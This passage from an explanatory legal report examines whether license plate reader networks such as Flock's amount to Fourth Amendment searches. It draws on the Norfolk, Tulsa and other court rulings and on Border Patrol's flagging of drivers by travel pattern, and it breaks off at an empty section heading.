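If sightings rose in proportion to cameras, Norfolk would need between 5,000 and 9,000 cameras to record its most frequently photographed drivers as often as phone companies recorded Carpenter's location. It would probably need more, because it has already covered many of its busiest intersections. Camera networks grow, and Flock's chief executive has said he wants a camera on every street corner. But a court that waited until cameras recorded drivers as often as in *Carpenter* would allow almost any smaller network.

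Davis wrote in a footnote that if cameras stood at one street corner after another, the case might come out the way the concurring Justices in *Jones* would have decided it. But he would not rule on cameras that did not exist yet. No single new camera would be enough to change the outcome, though. Each one would add a few sightings to a system that a court had already approved, and the city would have no particular reason to go back to the judge.

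Average density is therefore a poor measure of what police can learn, though it gives a rough idea of how complete a record is. It also hides the most revealing days, which an officer with three weeks of sightings can pick out. The cameras once recorded Arrington's car 14 times in a day.

### What the experts inferred

The drivers' lawyers asked two experts to measure what the system could reveal. Chad Higdon-Topaz, a professor of applied mathematics, generated more than 15,000 realistic car trips within Norfolk from regional transportation data and checked which cameras each one would pass. About 79 percent passed at least one. On 55 percent of the trips, an officer could have inferred the part of the route between the first camera and the last.

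He then considered a driver who regularly makes six different trips. If police have a 55 percent chance of being able to reconstruct each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance that they could reconstruct none is 0.45 to the sixth power, or less than 1 percent. His own calculation gave a 99.4 percent chance that police could reconstruct at least one trip and a 77.9 percent chance that they could reconstruct at least three.

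The simulation shows that the police could learn something about almost any regular driver's habits. But it assumes ideal conditions, and by "reconstruct" he meant only the stretch of a trip between cameras. The system can miss where someone came from and where they went, the two facts that matter most to their privacy.

Andrew Wheeler, a crime analyst, addressed this using the plaintiffs' actual sightings. On the day with 14 sightings, cameras recorded Arrington's car heading toward her father's neighborhood and, about an hour later, heading away from it. Wheeler inferred that she had visited him and how long she had stayed. He also identified Schmidt's regular trips to a supermarket. He admitted such inferences are not certain, but said police analysts would make them the same way.

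The city's expert, labor economist Valentin Estevez, had checked the areas around the cameras on Google Maps and Street View, and he called these conclusions speculative. He also produced the low daily averages that Davis used. He left out about half of the raw data because the plate was missing or incomplete, and he counted repeat pictures by the same camera within a minute only once. Leaving out repeats makes sense because police learn nothing new from a second picture taken seconds later, but leaving out partial plates is harder to justify when Flock advertises that officers can find cars from their appearance. Davis assumed in the drivers' favor that the count was too low, but found no evidence that it was far too low.

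He was not persuaded by the inferences either. He wrote that modeling a route someone might have taken is very different from recording the one they took. That is a fair criticism of the simulation, but it is less convincing about Arrington's visit, because the police in *Carpenter* also had to infer what a phone's user was doing in an area with thousands of buildings. Wheeler's inference was easy mainly because he knew where Arrington's father lived. An officer who didn't know that would learn that she had spent an hour in the neighborhood, and would have to look up who lived there.

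### The appeal

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit (No. 26-1227), which had ruled against Baltimore's planes by a single vote. In their April 2026 brief, Soyfer and Frommer argue that Davis applied the wrong test. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit had drawn the line at "prolonged tracking that can reveal intimate details through habits and patterns". It did not require a record of nearly everything, and it found a search even though the planes lost track of people every night.

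This is their best legal argument, because Davis mentioned habits and patterns only when he summarized their case. The city can answer that the planes tracked people continuously while in the air, and that Gregory relied on this when he wrote that the data captured everyone's movements outdoors.

The lawyers also say that Davis did not apply two other considerations from *Carpenter*, how cheap the surveillance is and whether it lets police look back in time. They calculate that Norfolk pays $437,500 a year for its 175 active cameras, while posting an entry-level officer at each location around the clock would take 525 officers and cost more than $32 million, about 73 times as much. But nobody would have paid for those officers, and an ordinary security camera outside a bank would look just as cheap compared with a round-the-clock guard. The ability to look back is the stronger point, because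 an officer at a street corner would not remember a particular car three weeks later.

Their second argument would change the law much more. They say that when the Fourth Amendment was written, "search" meant an effort to find something out, so the police search whenever they deliberately investigate. Most such searches would still be lawful because they are reasonable. An officer could look up a suspect's name on Google without a warrant, and hotlist alerts could continue, because they pick out only cars that police already have a reason to look for. But storing everyone's movements would be unreasonable. This approach separates alerts from the database, which is hard to do under the *Katz* test. Davis rejected the argument because Supreme Court precedent requires *Katz*, and the appeals court has to follow that precedent too.

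According to the brief, officers had run more than 230,000 searches of the database before any police official looked at the logs in May 2025. The three most common reasons they typed in, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly 75,000 searches. One officer repeatedly entered "protestor identification", and another typed "la la la la". Officers must now enter a case number or an emergency call number, but the department does not check that the numbers are real. Its representative testified that checking them would be "entirely too time consuming".

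That answer matters for any rule that lets officers search freely and relies on supervisors to catch abuse. The software answers a query in seconds, but a supervisor may need several minutes to find the case and judge whether the search was justified. The department has found two cases of misuse, neither through an audit. That count is a poor guide to how often misuse happens, because nobody was checking for most of the period.

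Groups that often disagree with one another support the drivers. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a brief, summarized in the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, stressing that the systems collect the movements of people who aren't suspected of anything in interconnected databases with inconsistent retention periods. EPIC (2026), a privacy research center, focused on how police can combine sightings with other data to work out who people are and what they are doing. The Policing Project, which had audited Baltimore's planes, urged the court in its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* to call the program a search because of its "sprawling surveillance capabilities". The libertarian Cato Institute's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) also asked for a reversal.

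Norfolk had support in the trial court, where the federal government filed a statement on its side and two outside groups filed briefs. The city mainly argued that it does not track drivers by collecting pictures, and that 75 camera clusters could not capture all of anyone's movements. After the city won, a spokesperson called the program "fully compliant with the Constitution", according to Courthouse News' *Judge holds Norfolk's license plate reader use constitutional*. In October, a local group rallied for Norfolk to cancel its camera contract, according to WHRO's *Anti-Flock camera group rallies to push Norfolk to cancel contract* (2026).

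The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by late November 2026. Crow's Nest's summary of a Virginian-Pilot story about the appeal from that time mentions no decision. The trial ruling and the drivers' opening brief both came before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, so the appeals judges will have to consider a precedent that Davis did not have. In January, Davis wrote that courts had "almost uniformly" let police search plate databases without a warrant. By November, courts had split, Sanders reported in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (2026).

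## The Tulsa traffic stop and the split over license plate searches

Schmidt and Arrington could not challenge searches of Norfolk's database because no officer had looked up their cars. A deputy sheriff in Oklahoma did look up Melisa Kyle's car, and on October 1, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant. Other judges ruled the opposite way in the weeks before and after.

### Fifty sightings of a rental car

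*Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz saw Kyle's car, which had California plates, change lanes without signaling in May 2026. Alaniz entered the plate number in Flock's national database, which returned more than 50 sightings from several states over the previous month. He pulled Kyle over, searched the database again and questioned her about where she had been. Then he searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) adds that the car was a rental.

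Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reported that Judge Sara Hill called the camera system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". Reason later reported that Alaniz typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the lookup before he had seen any violation. In Smalley's account, the lane change came before the lookup. In both accounts, Alaniz looked up the car because of its plate.

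Typing in the plate number took Alaniz about as much effort as it took Keeley, the officer in *Ellison*, in 2003. But Keeley learned who owned a van and whether the owner had an outstanding warrant, while Alaniz learned where a car had been over the course of a month.

The usual defense of such lookups is that *Knotts* left journeys on public roads unprotected. In *United States v. Kyle*, Hill, who cited *Chatrie* repeatedly, answered that phones also travel in public, where other people can see their owners. She accepted that Flock's cameras record people's movements in less detail than phones do, but she was concerned that the system records every passing car and "serves up the information to law enforcement on demand". Police could "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period" and use the results "for any purpose whenever convenient".

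Hill thought this was "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice", the possibility Rehnquist had set aside in *Knotts* for a later case. Sanders reports that Hill also warned that the spread of plate readers could turn them into something like "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city".

The ruling excluded the drugs as evidence, as well as the sightings. Police may search a car at the roadside without a warrant if they have probable cause, and the travel history was Alaniz's main reason for searching Kyle's. Hill ruled that Alaniz had obtained the history illegally, so he could not use it to justify the search. Without it he had little more than a missed turn signal, which might justify a ticket but not a search.

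The government could argue on appeal that Alaniz acted in good faith, since he ran the lookup a month before *Chatrie*, when almost every court allowed such lookups. He had no warrant to rely on, but the Supreme Court has extended the good-faith exception to officers who follow binding precedent. The argument would therefore depend on whether a ruling binding on Oklahoma officers had approved this kind of lookup.

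### How far the ruling reaches

More than 50 sightings in a month is a little under two a day. Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt's and Arrington's cars two to three times a day, and Davis thought that was far too few. The two results are hard to reconcile on numbers alone, but Davis counted only one city's cameras, while Kyle's sightings came from several states and showed long trips that no police department could have followed with its own cameras.

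Hill did not make clear how much the amount of data mattered. Kagan had written in *Chatrie* that the protection of phone records does not depend on how much information police obtain. On that view, retrieving a single stored sighting of Kyle's car would also have been a search. Hill wrote instead about tracking over an extended period and held that officers need a warrant for some lookups. She gave no minimum period, so a deputy who wants only the last two days of data cannot tell from her ruling whether to get a warrant.

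Whether Alaniz carried out a search depends on what privacy he invaded, not on how strong his reasons were, though his weak reasons make the ruling easy to sympathize with. If looking up a month of sightings is a search, even a detective with a strong suspicion needs a warrant, except in an emergency. The facts do support Judge Moore's fear in *Ellison* that an officer with no standard to follow can check anyone on a hunch.

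Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley that the decision was "a direct result of Chatrie". He said it was the first time a court had required a warrant for some plate reader searches. In his view, Hill chose to treat the cameras as a tracking system and not as "a fancy camera that catches numbers and letters". Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a lawyer for the Norfolk drivers, said the factors in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T" and that he expected more such rulings.

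Frommer overstates the fit, since plate cameras neither follow drivers indoors nor log a position every two minutes.

Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson told Smalley that the ruling went against "the overwhelming weight of authority", including recent decisions in Oklahoma. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* argues that cars on public roads are exposed to view and that the company's alerts "do not provide continuous following". That describes alerts fairly, but Alaniz used the stored sightings, which can show much of a route.

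### The rulings for the police

Flock is right that most courts have sided with the police. The first appellate decision, according to Kerr's Volokh Conspiracy post *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment*, was *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), from the highest court in Massachusetts. Detectives who suspected Jason McCarthy of dealing heroin used state police cameras at four fixed points on the two bridges that connect Cape Cod with the mainland. The system alerted them when his car crossed and showed them when it had crossed before.

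The judges applied the mosaic theory and found no search. They reasoned that "with enough cameras in enough locations", stored plate data would invade a reasonable expectation of privacy. The cameras' locations would matter as well as their number, since a camera near a home or a church reveals more than one on a highway. The cameras in McCarthy's case did not reveal enough, because they showed only when he entered or left the Cape. The judges compared this to phone location records from a network with only two towers. They declined to say how many cameras would be enough, and trusted that later cases would make the line clearer.

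Most cases since then have involved few cameras or few sightings, so they have done little to settle where the line is. In *United States v. Martin*, in the Eastern District of Virginia, a federal judge in Richmond refused to suppress evidence from Flock's database, which held three photographs of Kumiko Martin's car taken over 30 days. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* quotes the judge limiting the ruling to those facts, including the small number of cameras around Richmond at the time. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the Northern District of Ohio, the judge called the question "close and difficult" but also refused to suppress the evidence.

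In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered plate readers in *United States v. Porter*. An officer in Gautier, Mississippi, received an alert that a camera had read the plate of a car linked to Elijah Porter, who was wanted for aggravated assault. The officer found the car, stopped it and saw a pistol fitted with a switch that made it fully automatic. Gautier had at most ten plate cameras, and the judges thought the system was closer to the beeper in *Knotts* than to a phone company's records, because it recorded a car's position only occasionally and could not follow anyone off the road.

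The judges also pointed out that cameras had read Porter's plate earlier that day and the day before, but the officer could not find him in heavy traffic. This shows that an alert is a poor way to follow a moving car, but not how well the stored sightings show where the car has been. The judges admitted that the system let police look back in time to some extent, but they thought ten cameras made this much less intrusive than phone records.

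Within weeks of *Chatrie*, some scholars predicted that the decision would affect plate readers, The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* reported. The first court known to have considered the question found little effect. In September 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled in *United States v. Riley* on a search by police investigating two kidnappings, who had obtained four photographs from Culver City's cameras and four from Carson's. Kerr's summary at Reason quotes the judge's conclusion that police could infer some of Riley's route but could not recreate complete trips, even with information from other sources. The photographs also revealed nothing about his family, politics or religion.

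On October 2, the day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit arguing that San Jose's plate reader network violates the state constitution. Like the Norfolk drivers' suit, it challenged a city's whole program. Reason called the suit's failure much more typical than Kyle's success.

In late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked Lewis to follow *Kyle* and exclude the results of a plate database search. Lewis relied on *Knotts* and reasoned that Flock does not watch anyone around the clock, because it records drivers only when they pass a camera. He answered Hill's warning about future networks by writing, in words the judge in *Martin* had already used, that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities".

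| Ruling | Court | What police obtained | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McCarthy* (2020) | Massachusetts high court | Crossings of two bridges | No |
| *Martin* | Eastern District of Virginia | Three photographs in 30 days | No |
| *Porter* (March 2026) | Fifth Circuit | An alert in a town with about ten cameras | No |
| *Riley* (September 2026) | Federal trial court, Los Angeles | Four photographs from each of two cities | No |
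| *Kyle* (October 2026) | Federal trial court, Oklahoma | More than 50 sightings from several states in a month | Yes |

Counting these rulings overstates the consensus against Hill. She had far more sightings in front of her than the judges in *Martin* and *Riley* did, so a judge could accept all five results by holding that 50 sightings are enough and eight are not. The judges in the three oldest cases also ruled before *Chatrie*. Lewis, however, disagreed with Hill's reasoning itself.

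### Taking, keeping and looking up

Judges disagree partly because they use the word "search" for different police acts. A plate reader photographs a car, the system stores the sighting, and an officer may later look it up. Who can sue and what police have to change depend on which of these acts counts as the search.

The Norfolk drivers object to the stored record, not the photograph. If they are right, any driver the cameras recorded could sue, and a city might comply by deleting sightings sooner. Few people argue that taking the photograph is itself a search. If it were, a warrant would not help, because police cannot know in advance which cars will pass a camera. They would have to switch the cameras off or persuade a court that photographing everyone is reasonable.

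Hill's ruling covers the lookup, so Tulsa County can keep its cameras and records, but a deputy must get a warrant before reading a month of them. This fits Gregory's ruling on the Baltimore planes, which also depended on access to the data, and it gives officers a rule they can follow. Its weakness is that only people whose cars an officer has looked up can complain, and most of them will never know it happened. The police still hold records of everyone's movements, and the warrant rule protects drivers only if someone enforces it.

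Judges often mix these acts up. Hill excluded evidence because of a lookup, but her strongest language concerned the collection of data about every car. Lewis stressed how little information the cameras collect and retain, but the defendant had objected to a query. In *Porter*, the officer acted on an alert, but the judges also discussed the historical record. An alert does not fit neatly into any of the three acts, because it needs neither stored sightings nor a query from an officer.

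Judges also disagree about whether to consider what police got or what the system could have given them. In *Martin* and *Riley*, the judges mostly considered what police got, and nobody learned much about Martin from three photographs.

But officers learn the result only after the lookup. Suppose two deputies each look up a plate in the same database. One gets three sightings and the other gets 50, because the second driver happens to pass more cameras. If only results matter, only the first deputy acted lawfully, although both did the same thing and neither could have predicted the difference. As Kagan argued in *Chatrie*, officers need to know whether an act is a search before they begin.

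A court that looks at capability instead avoids this problem but has to decide which system it is judging. Gautier had about ten cameras. Alaniz searched a national network, so the number of cameras in Tulsa is a poor measure of what he could learn. In May 2025 authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion, Sanders writes, citing 404 Media. The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal, and it covered more cameras than any of these judges had been asked to consider. The county sheriff said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital.

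### Kerr's argument that there is no middle ground

In a lecture published in November as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Kerr argued that courts have two coherent choices, which are to treat the use of these cameras as always a search or as never a search on public roads. Most people probably want something in between, he said, but "it turns out there's no middle ground". He expects courts to divide sharply and move toward the extremes.

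He starts from the cases on beepers, GPS trackers and phones. If *Knotts* governs, a camera on a public road records only what anyone could see, and adding cameras does not change that. If *Chatrie* governs, police carry out a search whenever they consult a large record of people's locations, however little they retrieve. Either position gives an officer a clear answer before the lookup.

A rule based on the number of cameras, as the Massachusetts judges suggested, would encourage police to stay just under the limit. If the limit were 100, a city could install 99. If a neighboring city did the same and the two shared data, officers in either could search records from 198 cameras. A judge would then have to decide whether to add the two networks together, and whether to count cameras that belong to a store or a university. Stanford had 19 Flock cameras on campus until it changed providers.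 Some plate readers are mounted on patrol cars, so the number of places they cover changes by the hour.

Kerr also objects to a rule that would treat combining data from several cameras as a search, because judges would have to decide which combinations count. He made much the same criticism of the mosaic theory in 2012, but *Chatrie* has made one of his two alternatives more plausible. He now sees good reason to think the decision will lead courts to reconsider how the Fourth Amendment applies to plate readers.

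He is right that camera counts make a bad rule. In Norfolk, Davis ruled that 176 cameras were not enough "today", which leaves the city and its drivers unable to tell when the answer will change. But the extremes have problems too. If every lookup is a search, a detective normally needs a warrant to check whether a stolen car passed a camera an hour ago. If no lookup is a search, a city could put a camera on every corner and query the data for any reason, and the Fourth Amendment would not stop it. Judges may reasonably prefer an untidy rule to either extreme.

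Kerr's argument also leaves open where the "always" rule would stop. A detective who asks a gas station for yesterday's video is looking up where a car was, but Roberts wrote in *Carpenter* that he was not calling security cameras into question. A court would have to say when a few cameras become the kind of database that needs a warrant. If it answered with a number, it would face the difficulties of counting again.

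A court could base the rule on what the software does, requiring a warrant to retrieve a plate's past sightings but not to use hotlist alerts or ordinary video. Police could not avoid this rule by installing fewer cameras. It would treat a lookup of the past hour like a lookup of the past month, which may be stricter than necessary, and it would become harder to maintain as software learns to find cars in ordinary video. But it is easier to apply than a rule based on the number of cameras, and less drastic than a single rule for everything a plate reader does.

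### Three appeals

One trial judge's ruling does not bind another, so the next important rulings will probably come from the appeals courts. The Norfolk appeal is before the Fourth Circuit. The Eleventh Circuit heard argument in *United States v. Slaybaugh* on July 29, a month after *Chatrie*, and had not ruled by mid-September, when Kerr wrote about *Riley*. Its ruling will bind Lewis and every other federal trial judge in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

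The Fifth Circuit heard its next plate reader case on October 5. Runnels (2026) reports in *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search* that police used Flock's cameras to link Charles Brownlee to five armed robberies in the suburbs of Dallas and Fort Worth in 2024. Police used sightings of his car to compile what they called a "pattern of life." Judge Terry Means allowed the evidence, and Brownlee received a 60-year sentence. His lawyer, Matthew Wright, told the appeals judges that "no mortal human has ever possessed" such power to reconstruct a person's movements.

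Brownlee has to address *Porter*, because a panel of the Fifth Circuit normally follows earlier panels unless the Supreme Court has changed the law. He can argue that *Chatrie* changed it. He can also argue that an alert in a town with ten cameras has little in common with a travel history from Texas, which has an estimated 13,000 Flock cameras. The phrase "pattern of life" helps him because it describes what Ginsburg thought a month of GPS tracking revealed about Antoine Jones. Porter took his own case to the Supreme Court in July.

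Even if the judges agree that looking up Brownlee's movements was a search, he may stay in prison. The police looked him up in 2024, when nearly every court allowed it, and the judges could excuse the search because the police acted in good faith.

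## Border Patrol's search for suspicious driving patterns

Alaniz, the Tulsa deputy, picked one car and looked up where it had been. Software can instead compare the stored sightings of every car with patterns that police associate with crime, then give officers a list of drivers to look into. The officers no longer need a reason to pick a car, or even to have seen it. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, reports the ACLU's view that police are moving from investigating known suspects to using people's movements to create suspicion. The US Border Patrol has done this for years, and the Associated Press published the first detailed account of its program in November 2025.

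### How Border Patrol picks drivers

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) draws on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of court and government records. The monitoring program began about a decade ago to catch people smuggling drugs or migrants. In 2017 Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said it would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended, but some have become permanent. Agents hide the cameras in the orange and yellow barrels along American highways, and one near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico.

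Border Patrol also uses plate readers that belong to the Drug Enforcement Administration, private companies and local police, who often buy them with federal grants. For a time, it could use at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through Flock alone. Flock says it has paused that arrangement.

The agency uses the sightings to work out what it calls a vehicle's "pattern of life", and an algorithm flags unusual patterns for a person to inspect. Agents have looked for cars that seem to avoid official checkpoints. They have also had people stopped for driving on back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route, so it is hard to say how much the software determines which drivers are picked out. In group chats from the summer of 2025, agents and Texas deputies shared tips based on little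 more than a quick trip to the border and back, which a person could notice without an algorithm.

The agents usually leave the stop to local police. An officer who gets a tip follows the car until the driver breaks a traffic rule, pulls it over for that, and then asks about the trip. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because they wall off the tip from the official reason. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". In his reports he referred to the tip only as "prior knowledge", and a driver who never learns about the flag can't challenge it. Former officials said the agency would even propose dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its hidden cameras.

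One of the drivers was Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was taking packages from immigrant families in South Carolina to the Mexican border in February 2025. Border Patrol asked for a stop and suggested that his truck might contain contraband, and a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, then stopped him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck. His employer estimated the legal fees at $20,000.

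CBP told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework," federal law and the Constitution. It would not describe how it uses them, citing national security. It said Border Patrol mostly works within 100 miles of the border but may legally operate anywhere in the country. Within days, Senator Ed Markey urged CBP to "immediately cease" using the system, in a letter quoted in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025).

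### The stop that reached a jury

Alek Schott of Houston drove to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for work in March 2022 and stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the border. Federal agents knew about the hotel and knew he had met a female colleague there in the morning before a business meeting. Babb received the tip in a WhatsApp group. Charles (2026), in *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme*, writes that it came from a man Babb knew only as "Kiki", who he believed worked at a federal intelligence center in Laredo.

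Babb stopped Schott near San Antonio for drifting out of his lane, but Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had not. Schott refused to let the deputies search his truck, so Babb called for a drug-sniffing dog. According to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), body camera footage shows the handler gesturing upward just before the dog put its paws on the truck, which the officer recorded as an alert. Deputies searched the truck for 40 minutes and found nothing, which Babb told Schott is what happens "nine times out of ten".

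The sheriff's office told Schott that he could sue if he didn't like how it worked. On September 28, 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable for violating his Fourth Amendment rights and awarded him $76 for a stop that lasted 76 minutes.

The verdict was narrower than Schott's lawyers suggest when they say it struck down a surveillance program. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centered on evidence that Schott had broken no traffic rule and that the stop followed a county policy or custom. Border Patrol was not a defendant, and the jury did not have to decide whether agents may analyze everyone's trips or whether a suspicious pattern could ever justify a stop. Most drivers have no video to prove the officer wrong, and many commit some minor violation if an officer follows them long enough.

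### Teams that look at money as well as roads

In September 2026, *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, one in Spokane, Washington, and another in Laredo. They came to light through the case of Kyle Olson, who was stopped in May by a Montana highway patrol sergeant. The sergeant gave a partly covered license plate as the reason. The evidence that prosecutors had to share with Olson included a document by a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team. The agent had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", checked Olson's criminal history and alerted the sergeant.

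Olson was carrying marijuana products, which he said he was taking home from a licensed farm in California. Police charged him with driving under the influence, and he told Cox that prosecutors later added a charge of possession with intent to distribute. The agency would point to a case like this, in which a flag led police to something illegal, but one case does not show how many people with similar bank records the team flagged for nothing.

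CBP would not tell Cox what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants for the data. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* notes that the third-party doctrine still covers bank records, so warrantless access to someone's payments may be easier to defend under the Constitution than warrantless access to their phone's location history.

The federal program has faced little challenge in court. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* listed no ruling against it as of late October 2026. CBP described the teams' work only as "intelligence-informed analysis".

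### The same idea as a product

Local police can buy similar tools. Flock Safety advertises *Enhanced LPR* as a way to expose "plate swaps, convoys, and interstate travel patterns", and it includes a Convoy Search function. A convoy is a group of cars traveling together, such as a car loaded with drugs and another driving ahead to watch for police. Software can look for convoys by finding plates that pass several of the same cameras within a short time of each other. Two neighbors who leave for the same workplace at eight every morning would produce the same pattern.

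Flock has also advertised a feature called Multi-State Insights. In a press release quoted by the ACLU, the company said that it alerts police when "suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". This could mean that the feature is a hotlist alert with a wider reach, for cars that police already want, or that it treats a car as suspect because it has been in several states.

Such software does find criminals. According to a 2023 Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Watches Millions of Cars*, county police in New York had a program examine 1.6 billion plate records. It flagged David Zayas's gray Chevy because the car's nine trips from Massachusetts to different parts of New York were typical of a drug trafficker. Police stopped him and found crack cocaine and a pistol. In June 2026 civil rights groups sued Westchester County, north of New York City, to stop it from using its nearly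 600 plate readers, according to ABC News' *Motorists sue Westchester County over 1.6 billion license plate scans* (2026).

Grace Knowles was between jobs and driving around the country in September 2025 when an officer stopped her on the way from New Orleans to Florida, according to her account in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026). He first said she had been in the left lane too long, then told her that scanning her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He thought she was lying about New Orleans because his system had no sightings of her car there, and he relaxed only when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. The officer treated a gap in the camera record as evidence against her, whereas in the Norfolk case the gaps between cameras were a reason to think that drivers still had some privacy.

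### What an officer needs to stop a car

The Supreme Court held in 1996 that police may stop a car if they have probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic rule, even if they want to investigate something else. Whisper stops work because, under this rule, a court doesn't need to ask whether the flag was a good reason for the stop if the officer saw a real violation. Dindial and Berkowitz (2025) of the ACLU point out that state and local codes contain hundreds of violations unrelated to safety, such as tinted windows.

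Without a traffic violation, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop a driver, which means specific facts that give an objective reason to suspect that particular person of a crime. It requires less evidence than probable cause but more than a hunch. Officers also need it to keep a driver longer than it takes to deal with the ticket, such as while they wait for a dog. An officer may rely on another agency's tip, but only if that agency had reasonable suspicion itself. If Border Patrol had to defend a stop as based on reasonable suspicion, it would have to show how strong a reason the flag gave to suspect the driver.

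The closest Supreme Court case is *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). A Kansas deputy ran the plate of a pickup truck, as Keeley did with the van in *Ellison*, and learned that the license of its owner, Charles Glover, had been revoked. The deputy had seen no traffic violation, but he assumed, correctly, that Glover was driving and stopped the truck. Eight Justices held that he had reasonable suspicion. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it was common sense to infer that a car's owner is probably driving it, and that reasonable suspicion does not require an officer to be right more than half the time.

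If cameras checked every passing plate against a list of revoked licenses and alerted a nearby officer to each match, each stop would rest on the same inference as the deputy's, and the inference would be just as strong. Police would stop more people, including more spouses and children who had borrowed the car, but the share of mistaken stops would stay about the same. The reasoning in *Glover* therefore still holds when this kind of check is automated.

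Flags based on travel patterns are different because they start from lawful conduct. The deputy knew that a crime was under way if the owner was driving. An agent looking at Schott's trip knew only that he had spent a night near the border, and had to guess whether there was a crime and what it was.

Border Patrol can answer that the Supreme Court has accepted similar guesses. In 2002 it upheld an agent's stop of a minivan that had taken a dirt road around an Arizona checkpoint during a shift change. The facts, including the driver's stiff posture, each had an innocent explanation, but the Justices said that courts must consider them together. Prosecutors can therefore add up lawful behavior to justify a stop, even if they object when defendants add up lawful observations to show that a search occurred. A former Border Patrol official told the Associated Press that the algorithm was like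 a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to develop in the field.

But in 1980 the Court ruled that agents could not detain an air traveler mainly because he had arrived early in the morning from a city known for cocaine, carrying only a shoulder bag, since that described a large number of innocent passengers. To decide which of the two rulings applies to a travel pattern, a court would need to know how many innocent drivers share it.

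### Why most flagged drivers would be innocent

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software examines one million drivers, 100 of whom are smugglers. It flags 90 percent of the smugglers and only 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Smugglers | Other drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

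Of the 10,089 flagged drivers, 90, or about one in 112, are smugglers, even though the software correctly clears 99 percent of innocent drivers. Wrong flags outnumber correct ones because there are so many more innocent drivers than smugglers. In general, if a share *b* of drivers are offenders, and the software flags a share *d* of offenders and a share *f* of others, the share of flagged drivers who are offenders is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

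The share of correct flags depends heavily on whom the software examines. Suppose police run it only on 10,000 drivers using a remote road popular with smugglers, and all 100 smugglers are among them. It flags the same 90 smugglers but only 99 other drivers, so nearly half of the flags are correct. Under *Glover*, that could well be enough for a stop. The same software can be useful near a border crossing and nearly useless on traffic around Detroit or Houston. This is a strong argument against the expansion that the Associated Press described, whatever one's view of privacy.

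The real numbers are unknown. One former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. To do that well on a million drivers, the software in the example could flag only about 16 innocent people. The agent was probably counting stops he had picked himself rather than everything the algorithm flagged. A former official from another sector said he knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone. Babb's remark suggests a success rate of about 10 percent, but he was describing vehicle searches in general, not just those that began with a tip.

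In a separate opinion in *Glover*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a defendant can question an officer about how often such stops turn out to be right, and that a low enough rate could defeat reasonable suspicion. Software should make that rate easier to calculate, because it can record every flag and police can record what came of each one. But a defense lawyer would need those records, and CBP declines to discuss its methods, its data or its targeting criteria.

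### The agency's best reply

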